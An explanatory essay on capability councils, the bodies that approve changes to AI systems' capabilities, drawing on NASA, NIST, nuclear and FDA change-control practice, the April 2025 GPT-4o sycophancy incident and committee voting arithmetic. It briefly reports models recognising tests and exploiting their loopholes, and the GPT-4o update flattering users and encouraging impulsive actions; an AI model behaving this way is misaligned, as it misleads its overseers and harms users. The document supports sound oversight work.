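# Capability councils: who approves changes to an AI system's capabilities and how the decisions are recorded

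## What a capability council is

A capability council is a group inside an organisation that approves changes to what an AI system can do or what the organisation permits it to do. These capability changes include switching to a more capable model, adding a tool, widening a permission and removing a safeguard.

The term "capability council" has no settled use. AEGIS's *Article I — Bounded Capability*, a page from a small project on controls for AI agents, describes a similar idea without using the term. It defines a capability as a specific permission, such as reading a file or posting to a network address. An agent holds only the permissions registered and granted to it, and any change to the register needs authorisation and leaves an entry in the audit trail. This covers permissions well enough, but the register would not change if a better model were good at finding security holes with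 the same permissions as its predecessor.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers use their own names for the equivalent bodies and offices. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and General Counsel. The board oversees the company's work on its most advanced models and reviews risk assessments and safety protocols. It is less clear whether the board can refuse anything. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores developers' published safety policies, gave G42 half marks for having people who can advise and challenge management, but had to assume that the board plays this role.

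### Bodies that resemble it

A capability council is most likely to be confused with an enterprise AI council, a committee that governs how a company uses AI, much of it bought from others. Gatimu's *Creating an AI Council* describes one for organisations that adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Business units propose uses, and the council decides whether to approve them after weighing feasibility, desirability, viability, benefits and risks. It might decide, for example, whether the marketing department should draft its letters with the assistant, but the vendor has already decided what the assistant can do. Gatimu also has the council promote AI inside the company through newsletters and town halls and recommend further investment in it, which is awkward for a body that may have to reject proposed uses.

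The distinction is less clear when a customer extends the product. A bank that connects a purchased assistant to its payment system changes what the assistant can do. Whoever approves the connection is making the kind of decision a capability council makes, though they may not realize it.

An ethics board usually gives advice rather than making decisions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions internal panels that make decisions about new AI systems, and separately the advisory committees, trusts and ethics boards that offer guidance and oversight. *What Is an AI Council?*, a page from AI Council Toolkit, a small project site, says a council has standing members, regular meetings and defined decision rights, and is "not an ethics debating society". If management can go ahead despite a body's objection, the body is advisory, whatever its title.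 An ethics committee can also have the power to approve. NVIDIA's policy, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, is that an independent committee, such as its AI ethics committee, should approve the risk assessment for any model in the highest risk class.

The company's board of directors answers for the whole business and appoints the people who run it. A capability council normally sits well below the board and works with authority that the board or the chief executive has delegated, so directors depend on others to tell them whether the council does its job. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that internal auditors, independent of senior management, should check whether the company's risk management and controls work, and report directly to the board, typically to its audit committee. The reporting line matters because the members of a capability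 council are often senior managers, and auditors who reported to them would be assessing their own bosses' work.

### The basic concepts

A model is a computer program that takes an input and performs a task with it, such as predicting or generating text. Most current models learned to do this from data. A system is one or more models together with other components, such as a chat window, content filters or web access. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks that something can perform in specific conditions, and how competently it can perform them. A change in conditions can improve a capability without retraining, as when someone connects a model that is weak at arithmetic to a calculator. A council that reviews only new models will miss changes like that.

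An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model or system can do, how it can fail or what effects it may have. Evaluations supply most of the evidence a council sees. They can establish that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because the testers may have failed to draw it out. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

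Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capability, such as a filter on the model's answers, a limit on who may use it, or a requirement that a person confirm an action before it takes effect (a "human in the loop"). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use their own AI, points out that safeguards often make a system less useful. People inside a company will therefore have reasons to want them weaker. Researchers at AI companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Someone with access to such a model can use capabilities that the public version withholds, so removing a safeguard counts as a capability change.

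A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which stronger safeguards or a new decision become necessary. Developers usually write thresholds as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, then the company will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. This lets people debate the rule before the release of a finished product depends on it. They still have to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, which has proved difficult. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models had crossed one, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. A developer may then set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

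Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, often comes before public release. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before the public did, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors*. An internal system may also have permissions that no customer would get, over computing clusters, internal tools or even the training of its successor. Outsiders mostly cannot tell how often this happens or how much weaker internal safeguards are, and the paper acknowledges that its account is partly conjecture. It is clearer that internal use gets less scrutiny. When a public release goes wrong, users and journalists notice, and companies often respond with improvements. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds no comparable outside pressure on internal use, though internal choices shape what the company later releases. The council may therefore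 be the only check on an internal change.

Any approval involves four roles. The proposer asks for the capability change. The assessor tests it and reports on its risk. The decider is the person or body whose approval permits the change. The overseer reviews the decision afterwards and may be able to reverse it. A capability council is usually the decider, but organisations do not always need a committee for this. At NVIDIA, a business unit leader approves models one class below those that go to the independent committee. One person can hold several roles, which is convenient but causes many of the problems with approvals.

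### Configuration control boards

Engineers had a version of this problem long before AI. A large machine keeps changing while people build it, and a sensible improvement to one part can ruin another. In May 1964 General Phillips of NASA's Apollo programme issued a manual, modelled on Air Force procedures, that required a configuration control board at each space centre. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes how the boards worked at Kennedy Space Center. Specialists first reached technical agreement on how two pieces of equipment should fit together, then sent their proposal to a board. The board circulated a "request for impact" around the centre to find out whether the change would harm anyone else's work. It also collected the cost of the modification and the dates by which operations and maintenance crews needed it. If the board found no problems, it notified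 the other centres to go ahead.

NASA required each centre to formalise every decision about equipment shared between centres in a numbered directive. The directive's number appeared on the technical document, so a reader could trace a drawing back to the decision. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Technical Data Release Procedures* (1965), written for Apollo's guidance and navigation system, lists the board's "authorizing" members separately from its "participating" members, who included a document controller and sat on the board without the power to approve.

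The boards could also be slow. By 1968 Kennedy had a backlog of unapproved interface documents, which worried NASA officials because unapproved interfaces might not fit. Boeing investigators blamed extraneous material in the documents and a complicated, time-wasting process. The centre overhauled its procedures and cleared the backlog before the first crewed launch that October. The delay had carried its own safety risk, which is a reason for caution about adding more approvals.

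Computing adopted the practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *configuration control board* as a group of qualified people responsible for regulating and approving changes to a system's hardware, software and documentation throughout its life. The board protects a baseline, which NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2021) defines as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on, and that they may change only through change control.

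The rule for such changes is control CM-3 in NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, a page from the US government programme that assesses cloud services, carries the current text. Under CM-3 an organisation has to:

- decide and document which types of change need control;
- review each proposed change and approve or refuse it, with explicit consideration of its effects on security and privacy;
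- document the decisions;
- carry out the changes it has approved;
- keep records of the changes for a set period;
- monitor and review the activity around them;
- coordinate and oversee the whole process through a designated body that meets at set times or on set occasions.

NIST lets each organisation decide who sits on the body, when it meets and how long records are kept. NIST's commentary, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, names configuration control boards and "change advisory boards" as bodies that review and approve changes. One stricter addition calls for software that blocks a change until the designated approvals arrive, and another calls for analysing the change in a separate test environment before it reaches a live one. FedRAMP assigns both only to Class D, the most extensive of its three listed baselines.

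Most of this carries over to AI, with one large difference. An Apollo engineer could read a drawing and work out roughly what a new part would do, but nobody can do that with a newly trained model. Some capabilities arise unexpectedly in training and, as Bengio and colleagues note, are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. A council can therefore know the exact configuration it is approving and still not know what the system can do. Evaluations reveal some capabilities but not all, and developers may discover others only when their own staff start using the system.

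### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a software company has a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code over many steps with little guidance. The agent can edit code in a test environment, a copy of the company's systems where mistakes don't reach customers. An engineer reviews each finished piece of work and confirms its release to the live systems. The product team finds this slow and asks the company to let the agent release code without a person confirming each release.

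The product team's request is a capability change because it widens a permission and removes a safeguard, either of which would be enough. The model itself would not change, and neither would its scores on a test of coding skill. Every release is a change to the live systems, which CM-3 covers, and until now an engineer has confirmed each one. A single approval of this request would replace all those later confirmations, for code that has not been written yet.

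The product team is the proposer, but the other roles are still open. The head of product might feel entitled to approve the request in a chat message that afternoon, while the security team assumes that nothing will happen without its consent. If the agent releases faulty code six months later, somebody will want to know whether the approval covered that kind of code, which tests the approver had seen, and whether anyone had set a limit. The company therefore needs to settle who may approve the request, and how people can later tell what was decided and why, before it answers the product team.

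## Which changes need approval

The product team's request leaves the coding agent's model alone, so a company that reviews only new models would never look at it. Reviewing new models is an easy rule to follow, because a new model usually arrives with a name and a launch date. Most other capability changes have neither, and the rule misses some part of every kind:

- A new training run produces a new model, so the rule does cover it, but often too late. If the review starts at launch, staff may already have used the model for months.
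- Further training changes a model that keeps its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each with new training, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).
- Better prompting or surrounding software gets more out of the same model. A program might let it retry failed work, or split a job between several copies. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how the company handles severe risks, staff treat a one-off test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because such techniques keep improving.
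- New tools or data extend what the same model can reach. OpenAI's top tier for cyberattack ability covers a "tool-augmented model", so a model could fall short of the tier alone and reach it once somebody connects the tools.
- Wider permissions let an agent use an old tool in a new place. Under the AEGIS rules each grant covers a particular agent, action and target, so a move from a test server to a live one would need a new grant.
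- A weakened safeguard changes what people can get from a model, or what it can do unchecked, while the model stays as it was. Switching off a filter counts, and so does checking one answer in a hundred where staff used to check one in ten.
- A changed system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives ahead of every conversation, can alter its behaviour for all users at once without any training, as xAI found in 2025 after an unauthorised edit to the prompt of its Grok chatbot.
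- A move from research to internal or public use changes nothing in the model, only whom and what it can affect. A rule about launches catches the public release and misses the internal one. EU regulators treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

One request can fall into several of these classes, as the product team's does. Reviewers can use the classes to decide where to look, but not how much review a change needs, because nearly every class includes trivial changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a system prompt. A council that met to discuss each of these would have little time for more important changes. An organisation can decide which changes need approval by using capability thresholds, a fixed list, a screening test, or advance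 approval for a defined range of changes.

### Thresholds and fixed lists

With capability thresholds, the size of the review depends on what the system can do, regardless of how it gained that ability. OpenAI's framework, as of May 2026, sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. A model reaches the second cyber tier if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before deploying a model, OpenAI tests it and compares the results with preset scores that indicate it may have reached a new tier.

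An engineer who connects a tool to a model can't tell from the tier descriptions whether the model has moved up a tier, so somebody has to decide to run the tests. OpenAI therefore needs separate triggers for testing. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to think that a model's risks have materially changed. Thresholds also cover only the harms they were written for. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and has no tiers for it.

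A fixed list, like the AEGIS register of permissions, is easier to apply. An organisation can also list types of change, such as any new tool or any edit to a filter, and send all of them to the council. Staff can follow such a list without judging risk, which helps when the person making the change is in a hurry and would prefer not to need approval. But a spelling correction may then need the same approval as a dangerous edit, and the list omits any change its writers didn't foresee.

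The European Commission uses a numerical threshold for the narrower purpose of deciding when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) base the threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The modifier becomes a provider when its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the Act's "systemic risk" class and a third of 10²³ for any other model.

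The European Commission set the threshold high so that most fine-tuning would fall below it. Anyone whose modification exceeds the threshold has to document only that modification. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the Commission still expects a case-by-case assessment.

The test would be nearly useless to a capability council, because a new tool or a wider permission takes no training compute, and a short round of training can remove a safeguard. The test also applies only when someone other than the original provider changes the model. If the original provider keeps training its own model, the Commission regards the result as the same model, however much compute the training uses.

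CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that AI systems come under a different rule, which has no compute test. A company whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider, though the risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. A legal department could correctly advise that a change creates no new duty under either rule, and the product team could easily mistake this for permission.

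### The nuclear screening test

Operators of American nuclear power plants make many changes, most of them harmless, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can't review them all. It uses a rule, 10 CFR 50.59 (*Changes, tests, and experiments* in the online eCFR), to determine which ones need its approval. The rule's baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and evaluates possible accidents. The rule defines a change as an addition, modification or removal that affects a part's intended function, how people perform or control that function, or the evaluation that shows the part will work.

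NRC guidance puts the steps in order: reviewers determine whether the rule applies, screen the change, and then evaluate it. The operator needs a licence amendment before going ahead if the change would:

1. cause more than a minimal increase in how often an accident covered by the report occurs;
2. cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions;
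3. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of an accident covered by the report;
4. cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction;
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the report;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the report;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
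8. depart from a method of evaluation that the report used for the design or the safety analysis.

The operator needs a licence amendment if any of the eight answers is yes. It also needs one to change the technical specifications in the licence, even if all eight answers are no.

For the coding agent, the closest equivalent to a safety report would be the company's record of its original decision to approve the agent. Suppose that record lists faulty code reaching customers as a risk, and gives the engineer's check as the reason it should be rare. Removing the check then makes the answer to the first question yes. The answer to the fifth is probably also yes, because an agent that releases code overnight could build on its own mistake several times before anyone arrives at work. The eighth question is easy to overlook but may be the most useful to an AI developer, because it applies when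 a team leaves the system unchanged but replaces a hard test with an easier one.

An operator that decides a change needs no amendment must keep a written evaluation giving its reasons. It must also report its changes to the NRC at least every 24 months, with a summary of each evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures, tests and experiments for five years. These records are the part most worth copying, because organisations tend to document the changes they send for approval, but after an accident investigators will also want to know about changes that someone judged too small to send.

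The rest is harder to apply to AI. A nuclear operator can often calculate an accident's frequency or consequences, so it can check whether an increase is "more than minimal". AI developers seldom have such numbers, so they would have to answer the first four questions by judgement, and the people judging would often be those who want the change. Stricter wording has drawbacks too. Before the NRC revised the rule in 1999, operators wrote lengthy evaluations of insignificant changes and withdrew some beneficial ones to avoid the amendment process.

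### Approval in advance for medical devices

A December 2022 law lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes, such as retraining the software, together with the device. The manufacturer describes these changes in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan have three parts, which the 2024 version defined more fully.

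The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer plans. The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, including the results a modified version must achieve. The manufacturer uses the Impact Assessment to weigh the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how it will reduce the risks.

Suppose a product finds fractures in X-rays. The description might cover retraining on images from a new brand of scanner. The protocol would specify the test images and could require that the new version miss no more fractures than the old one. The impact assessment might address whether better results on the new scanner come with worse results for patients whose hospitals have the old one. If the retrained version passes, the manufacturer can introduce it without another submission. If it fails, or if the manufacturer wants the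 product to detect tumours as well, the plan does not cover the change. A plan can also include changes that the software makes automatically, without a person approving each one.

The method only works for changes that somebody can describe and test beforehand. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of a related FDA draft, quotes the agency as wanting "only a few, specific modifications" rather than a list of everything a manufacturer might do. A plan could cover retraining on a particular scanner's images, but not replacing a general-purpose model with a better one, because nobody can list the new model's abilities in advance. A council could still use such plans for routine changes and meet to consider the rest.

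### Small changes that add up

Suppose the software company changes its coding agent several times over a year. In March the agent gets access to error logs. In May it is allowed to retry failed jobs, in August it starts work on a second product, and in November engineers start confirming its releases in groups. Each change is small, and each approval may have been reasonable. But no one approved the combination that exists by December, with the agent rewriting code across two products and an engineer glancing at forty changes at a time.

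Even a strict numerical limit can allow a series of small changes to use up most of a safety margin. NRC staff treated an increase in an accident's consequences as minimal if it used up no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the current calculated value and the regulatory guideline. If every change uses the full 10 per cent, each still counts as minimal, but only 0.9ⁿ of the original gap remains after n changes. That is 48 per cent after seven changes and 12 per cent after twenty. In 1999, advisers to the NRC objected that the 10 per cent figure lacked sufficient justification, and raised the issue of how to manage incremental changes.

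Part of the problem is that the baseline can move. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the safety report includes revisions from earlier changes, so the operator compares each new change with a plant it has already altered. The FDA, by contrast, requires a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new device based on its similarity to one already on the market to compare it with the older device as it was before any changes under a plan. Under the draft guidance described in Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023), manufacturers making changes within a plan should compare each modified version with the unmodified device, explain how one modification affects another, and assess the collective impact of all modifications.

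A council can adopt this approach by setting a cumulative baseline, the last version that received a full review. The assessor then compares each proposal with both that version and the current one. The baseline changes only after the council does another full review. This takes some effort, because somebody has to keep the old version, or at least its test results, usable.

Expiry dates end permissions that people have forgotten. AEGIS provides for temporary grants with expiry dates, so access given for one project need not outlast it. An expiry date is harder to enforce for a model that customers depend on, because the company will be tempted to extend the approval on the last day without reviewing it.

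Periodic review catches changes that nobody submitted for approval, such as users finding a new way to use the system. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report that justifies their risks. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, counting small changes together, or if the model is similarly safe or safer. It also skips the update if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This saves work on a model about to be replaced, but the release may be delayed, and the old model may stay in use with an out-of-date report.

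### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Changes released together can also interact badly. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which some 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

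The update combined several candidate improvements, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI had tested many such changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

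The update did go through a review. It generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are automated tests on prepared questions and tasks. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like it. OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these were mostly about harm by malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

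OpenAI then had to weigh good metrics against the experts' vague unease. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much weight on short-term feedback. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, thought the biggest miss was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the experts. That seems right, though it is easier to say in hindsight. The experts' remarks were subjective, and a company that stopped for every such remark would release very little.

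On 2 May OpenAI announced that it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour for each launch, and that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would be formal grounds for blocking one. It had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it in advance, but it now said, "There's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Indirect measurements or testers' impressions could now be enough to block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. OpenAI also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build better evaluations (including one for sycophancy), and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

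Most ways of deciding which changes need approval would have made little difference here. No capability threshold covered flattery. A fixed list would have required a review, but the update was already getting one. A plan approved in advance might well have used the same A/B tests to decide whether the update passed. Asking whether the change weakened an existing control might have led reviewers to examine the reward signals, if anyone had known then that the main signal was holding flattery in check. A council therefore also has to decide which findings can stop a change before it sees encouraging results.

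### Sorting the coding-agent request

The software company could combine the methods. Staff would stop and ask when a change is of a type on a short list, and a few written questions would then determine whether it needs to go to the council or needs only a recorded reason. The council could approve some routine work in advance. The product team's request and five variants of it might be handled as follows.

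| Request | Kind of change | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Release code without a person confirming each release (the original request) | Wider permission, removed safeguard | Full decision by the council |
| Switch to the vendor's newer model with the same permissions | New model | Repeat the tests, then full decision |
| Let engineers confirm releases in batches of fifty | Weakened safeguard | Full decision |
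| Let the agent search customer records while it fixes faults | New data, wider permission | Full decision, with an expiry date |
| Add a rule about code layout to the system prompt | Changed system prompt | Screen it and record why it needs no decision |
| Release spelling corrections to help pages without confirmation for ninety days, if automated checks pass | Wider permission and removed safeguard, within a narrow range | Approve the range once, in advance |

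The batches of fifty are the most likely to go ahead without approval. An engineering manager could introduce them in a team meeting as a way to save time, and a person would still nominally confirm every release.

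## Who may approve a change, and how many must agree

The software company now knows that the product team's request needs a full decision, but the head of product and the security team each still expect to have the final say. People use the word "approval" for four different powers:

- The power to recommend is a right to give advice, which the decider may ignore. An assessor usually has only this power.
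- The power to decide makes a change permitted.
- The power to veto stops a change, but cannot start one.
- The power to reverse undoes a decision afterwards, by withdrawing an approval or overturning a refusal.

The head of product is claiming the power to decide, and the security team is claiming a veto. The product team can read a phrase like "security has to sign off" to mean that security must see the request, while security reads it to mean that they can block the request, and nobody notices the difference until they disagree.

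The power to reverse a change is useful only if the company can undo it. The software company could restore the engineer's check on its coding agent within minutes. But a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers from training that people need to run the model, cannot get the copies back, so anyone who might object to publication needs a veto rather than a right to reverse it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes dividing these powers for internal deployment. A team of technical and governance staff would test a model before colleagues could use it, put restrictions in place and report to an oversight board. The board would decide whether to allow internal use, asking outside experts if it was unsure, and would write the policy on who could use the model and for what. It could later review how staff were using the model and audit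 their permissions, especially after a near miss, so it would be checking its own work. Once a model mattered to national security, government officials might sit on the board or be able to veto some decisions.

### One person or a committee

Apollo's proposal gives the decision to a board. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) note that people are often reluctant to leave important decisions to one person, because anyone can make mistakes. They also note that committees take many working hours.

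The main argument for one named decider is accountability. If the coding agent releases faulty code, everyone knows whom to ask about the approval, so the decider has a reason to read the test results before signing. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) mentions a chief risk officer as a single point of accountability who could help a board of directors act on risks. But relying on one person also creates a single point of failure, since they may be ill, mistaken or under pressure from a boss who wants to release the product.

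A committee is harder to pressure than one person and may notice more, but each member may assume that another has read the results. Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a survey by two companies that sell automation software, gives some sign of this risk. It sorted respondents' companies into four groups by how they managed changes. In the group with the most approvals of every kind, people commonly approved changes without proper consideration or bypassed the process. They were also the most confident of the four groups that their process worked. Another group that relied heavily on formal approvals tended to follow its rules, so a committee need not approve changes carelessly.

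### Five votes

To see what a committee can add, suppose a council has five members who judge independently, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If any one of them decided alone, 20% of unsafe changes and 90% of safe ones would pass.

Under majority rule, an unsafe change passes if three, four or five members approve it. There are ten possible groups of three, five possible groups of four and one group of five, so the probability is:

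10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

By the same calculation, the majority passes 99.1% of safe changes. It passes only 5.8% of unsafe ones, so it does better than the single decider on both counts. If all five must agree, only 0.03% of unsafe changes pass (0.2⁵), but the share of safe changes that pass also falls, to 59.0% (0.9⁵).

The majority's advantage is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each member of a group is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. A majority of eleven such members would pass 1.2% of unsafe changes. The theorem does not extend to unanimity, because if a hundred people all had to approve, hardly any safe change would pass.

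Engineers have a similar result about building reliable systems from unreliable parts. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, points out that complete reliability requires infinitely many parts, at infinite cost, so the result is little help to anyone designing an organisation.

Lack of independence is the bigger problem for a capability council. Its members usually read the same report by the same assessor, so if a model behaved well only because it recognised the test, all five will be reassured for the same bad reason. Suppose that all five share a single judgement 30% of the time, with the same error rates as any one member's, and judge independently otherwise. The majority now passes 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.058, or 10.1%, of unsafe changes.

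| Approvals needed | Unsafe changes passed, independent | Safe changes passed, independent | Unsafe changes passed, 30% shared | Safe changes passed, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% | 10.1% | 96.4% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 91.9% | 6.5% | 91.3% |
| Five of five | 0.03% | 59.0% | 6.0% | 68.3% |

Shared judgement weakens the unanimity rule most, raising the proportion of unsafe changes it passes from about one in three thousand to one in seventeen. Adding members can't bring that proportion below 6%, because they all make the same mistake in the cases where they share a judgement. A second assessor who uses different tests would probably help more than a sixth member.

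Whether to require three, four or five approvals depends on how much worse it is to pass an unsafe change than to stop a safe one. Sah and Stiglitz analyse the trade-off between rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones, and work out the best level of consensus for a committee. Suppose that ten of every hundred proposals are unsafe and that members judge independently. Raising the requirement from three approvals to four then stops about 0.5 more unsafe changes per hundred proposals, but also 6.6 more safe ones. That is worthwhile if passing an unsafe change is at least 13 times as bad as stopping a safe one. Going from four to five is worthwhile only if it is at least about 460 times as bad. A council might reasonably set the ratio that high for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but hardly for a coding agent.

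### Voting with an eye on the others

The arithmetic also depends on members voting according to what they think. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a unanimity rule gives members a reason to vote against their own judgment. Their model is about juries, but a council that must agree to approve a change is in much the same position as a jury that must agree to convict.

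Suppose a member finds something worrying in the test results. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, because otherwise the change fails anyway. She should therefore consider how likely the change is to be safe if all four have approved it. With the error rates above, the probability of four approvals and one refusal is 0.9⁴ × 0.1 for a safe change and 0.2⁴ × 0.8 for an unsafe one, so the first is about 51 times as large. If she initially thought the change was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, she should approve despite her worry, unless she thinks passing an unsafe change is more than 51 times as bad as refusing a safe one.

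Her colleagues can reason the same way, and then she learns much less from their approvals. If the two errors are equally bad, the equilibrium is for a worried member to approve about 45% of the time. The council then passes 5.6% of unsafe changes, almost as many as it would under majority rule with honest voting, and only 75.5% of safe ones. With ten members it passes 7.4% of unsafe changes. Feddersen and Pesendorfer found more generally that both kinds of error can be common under unanimity, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

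The effect shrinks as the stakes rise. If members consider an unsafe approval ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the council of five approves 0.3% of unsafe changes. If they consider it more than 51 times as bad, each member votes according to their own judgment. Unanimity is therefore most likely to work as intended for the most dangerous changes, provided the members agree on how dangerous those changes are.

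Discussion also matters, because real committees talk before they vote. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the model and finds general conditions under which jurors do best to vote honestly. Under those conditions, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people in a laboratory, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information suggested innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer had predicted, but the theory predicted group decisions less well. Feddersen later said in *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) that unanimity seems to promote discussion less well than some people had thought.

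A council can guard against some of this by having each member write down a view, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. A member worried by the test results then has to say so before she knows whether four colleagues disagree. Members can still change their minds in the discussion.

### Many may stop, few may start

Another approach is to let many people stop a change but only a few start one. Starting a change by mistake may do harm that nobody can undo, which is worse than the delay that usually results from stopping one by mistake. The people who notice a problem are also often too junior to decide anything. The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update, for instance, could only make recommendations.

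More unsafe changes get through when any one of several managers can approve a change alone. Suppose there are five managers, and the product team asks them in turn until one agrees. With the error rates above, 67% of unsafe changes (1 − 0.8⁵) get through. People do this without bad intent, since it feels natural to ask someone else when the first manager is unhelpful.

Economists have defended a similar arrangement, though. Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compare hierarchies, where a project needs approval at several levels, with "polyarchies", where any of several people or firms can take it on. They thought the conditions that favour polyarchies were more plausible than those that favour hierarchies. Their conclusion makes sense for an economy, where another firm can take up a good idea that one firm rejects, and a bad idea mostly hurts the firm that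 tries it. It is less convincing when a single bad approval could harm a great many people who had no part in the decision.

Stopping changes can also do harm. If each person with a veto wrongly objects to 10% of safe changes, two such people stop 19% of them, five stop 41% and ten stop 65%. Some of those changes will be protective, such as a security fix or a better filter, and delaying them creates risk, as Kennedy Space Center's backlog did.

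Much of this drawback comes from treating every stop as final. An organisation can let any engineer or tester pause a change by giving a written reason. The pause lapses after, say, two working days unless the council upholds it. The final veto can be limited to one or two people. Restarting after an upheld pause requires the same approval as the original start, because otherwise the product team could quickly undo the stop.

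A named decider can fit into this arrangement. If one person decides and two others can each veto, 0.8% of unsafe changes and 72.9% of safe ones pass when all three judge independently. Requiring four approvals out of five would pass slightly fewer unsafe changes and many more safe ones, but it would take more people's time and make it less clear who was responsible. A compromise is to require four votes and have the chair sign the decision and take responsibility for it.

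### Choosing members and counting them

The figures depend on members being competent and willing to refuse a change. Schuett and colleagues think that appointing the right people matters more than most other choices, and the record of past boards supports this view. Google closed its external AI council in 2019, a week after announcing it, after protests over some of the members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee should often choose the first members, because choosing well takes time and expertise. If the board then appoints its own later members, the company has less chance to gradually change the board's direction. But the board could also become insular, which is a reason for fixed terms. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content decisions on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice.

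Removing a member needs stricter rules than appointing one. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and would not let a company remove members for the substance of their decisions. Otherwise a company could replace anyone who refused to approve a popular product. Members can also leave in protest. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations drew attention to the plan but left the board without most of the people who objected to it.

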